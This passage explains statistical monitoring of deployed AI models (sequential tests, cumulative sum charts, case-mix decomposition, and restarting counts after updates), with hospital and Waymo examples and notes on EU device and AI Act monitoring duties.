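Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a hospital tests each week's results at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed. A sequential test limits this risk. Suppose *q*₀ is an acceptable failure rate and *q*₁ is a higher rate that would justify action. The hospital starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by *q*₁ ÷ *q*₀ after each failure and by (1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀) after each success. It investigates if the score reaches 20. If cases are independent and the true failure rate is at or below *q*₀, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the hospital checks the score.

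With rates of 1% and 2%, each failure doubles the score and each success lowers it by about 1%. After 1,000 cases, 10 failures would give a score of 0.04, and 20 would give a score of about 50, well past the limit. If the true rate were 2% from the start, the alarm would come after roughly 800 cases.

This test is slow to detect that a model has got worse after a long good period. After 10,000 cases with 100 failures, the score would be so low that detecting a rise in the failure rate to 2% would take nearly 9,000 more cases. The cumulative sum chart, which factories have used since the 1950s, solves this by never letting the score fall below 1. The chart will eventually raise a false alarm, so it needs a higher limit. A limit of 100,000 keeps false alarms at least 100,000 cases apart on average, and the chart would then detect a rise to 2% after about 3,000 cases.

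### Changes in the mix of cases

A higher failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become worse at any particular kind of case. The change divides exactly into two parts:

change = sum of (*s*′ − *s*) × *e* + sum of *s*′ × (*e*′ − *e*)

Here *s* and *e* are a slice's earlier share of cases and error rate, *s*′ and *e*′ are the current values, and each sum runs over all slices. The first part comes from the new mix of cases, and the second from changes in error rates within slices.

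Suppose emergency patients' share of a hospital's cases falls from 60% to 40%, and ward patients' share rises from 40% to 60%. The model's error rate stays at 4% for emergency patients but rises from 10% to 12% for ward patients, so the overall rate rises from 6.4% to 8.8%. Half of that increase comes from the new mix of patients and half from worse performance on the wards. Retraining might help with the worse performance, while the new mix may require a different threshold or more staff to check ward patients.

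Testers can monitor the mix of cases without waiting for outcomes. In a hospital, they can compare each week's patients with the test set by age, ward and other characteristics, and track the share of cases the model flags. A sudden change doesn't prove that the error rate has risen, but it is a good reason to review more cases. Results for kinds of cases that were absent from the test, such as a driverless car's first trips on motorways or in snow, need to be counted separately from the start.

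### Starting a new count after an update

Salako and Muhammad warn that their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in operating conditions. After an update, monitors should start a new count, though the old version's record can still provide some evidence.

Waymo combines all its software releases in its main figures. It argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Both points are fair, but pooling can hide a recent decline in performance. As a rough check, subtracting the rounded totals through December 2025 from those through June 2026 gives about 64 injury crashes in the first half of 2026, compared with the roughly 361 Waymo would expect from human drivers. That is again 82% fewer, so there is no sign of a decline, although several releases may have been in use during those six months.

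European law requires some monitoring of this kind. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, manufacturers must already collect and analyse data on each device throughout its lifetime. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan and report serious incidents. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them and keep their logs for at least six months. These AI Act duties had not taken effect by October 2026. Six months of logs may be too short to capture rare failures or outcomes that take a year to appear, so a hospital would often have good reason to keep them longer.
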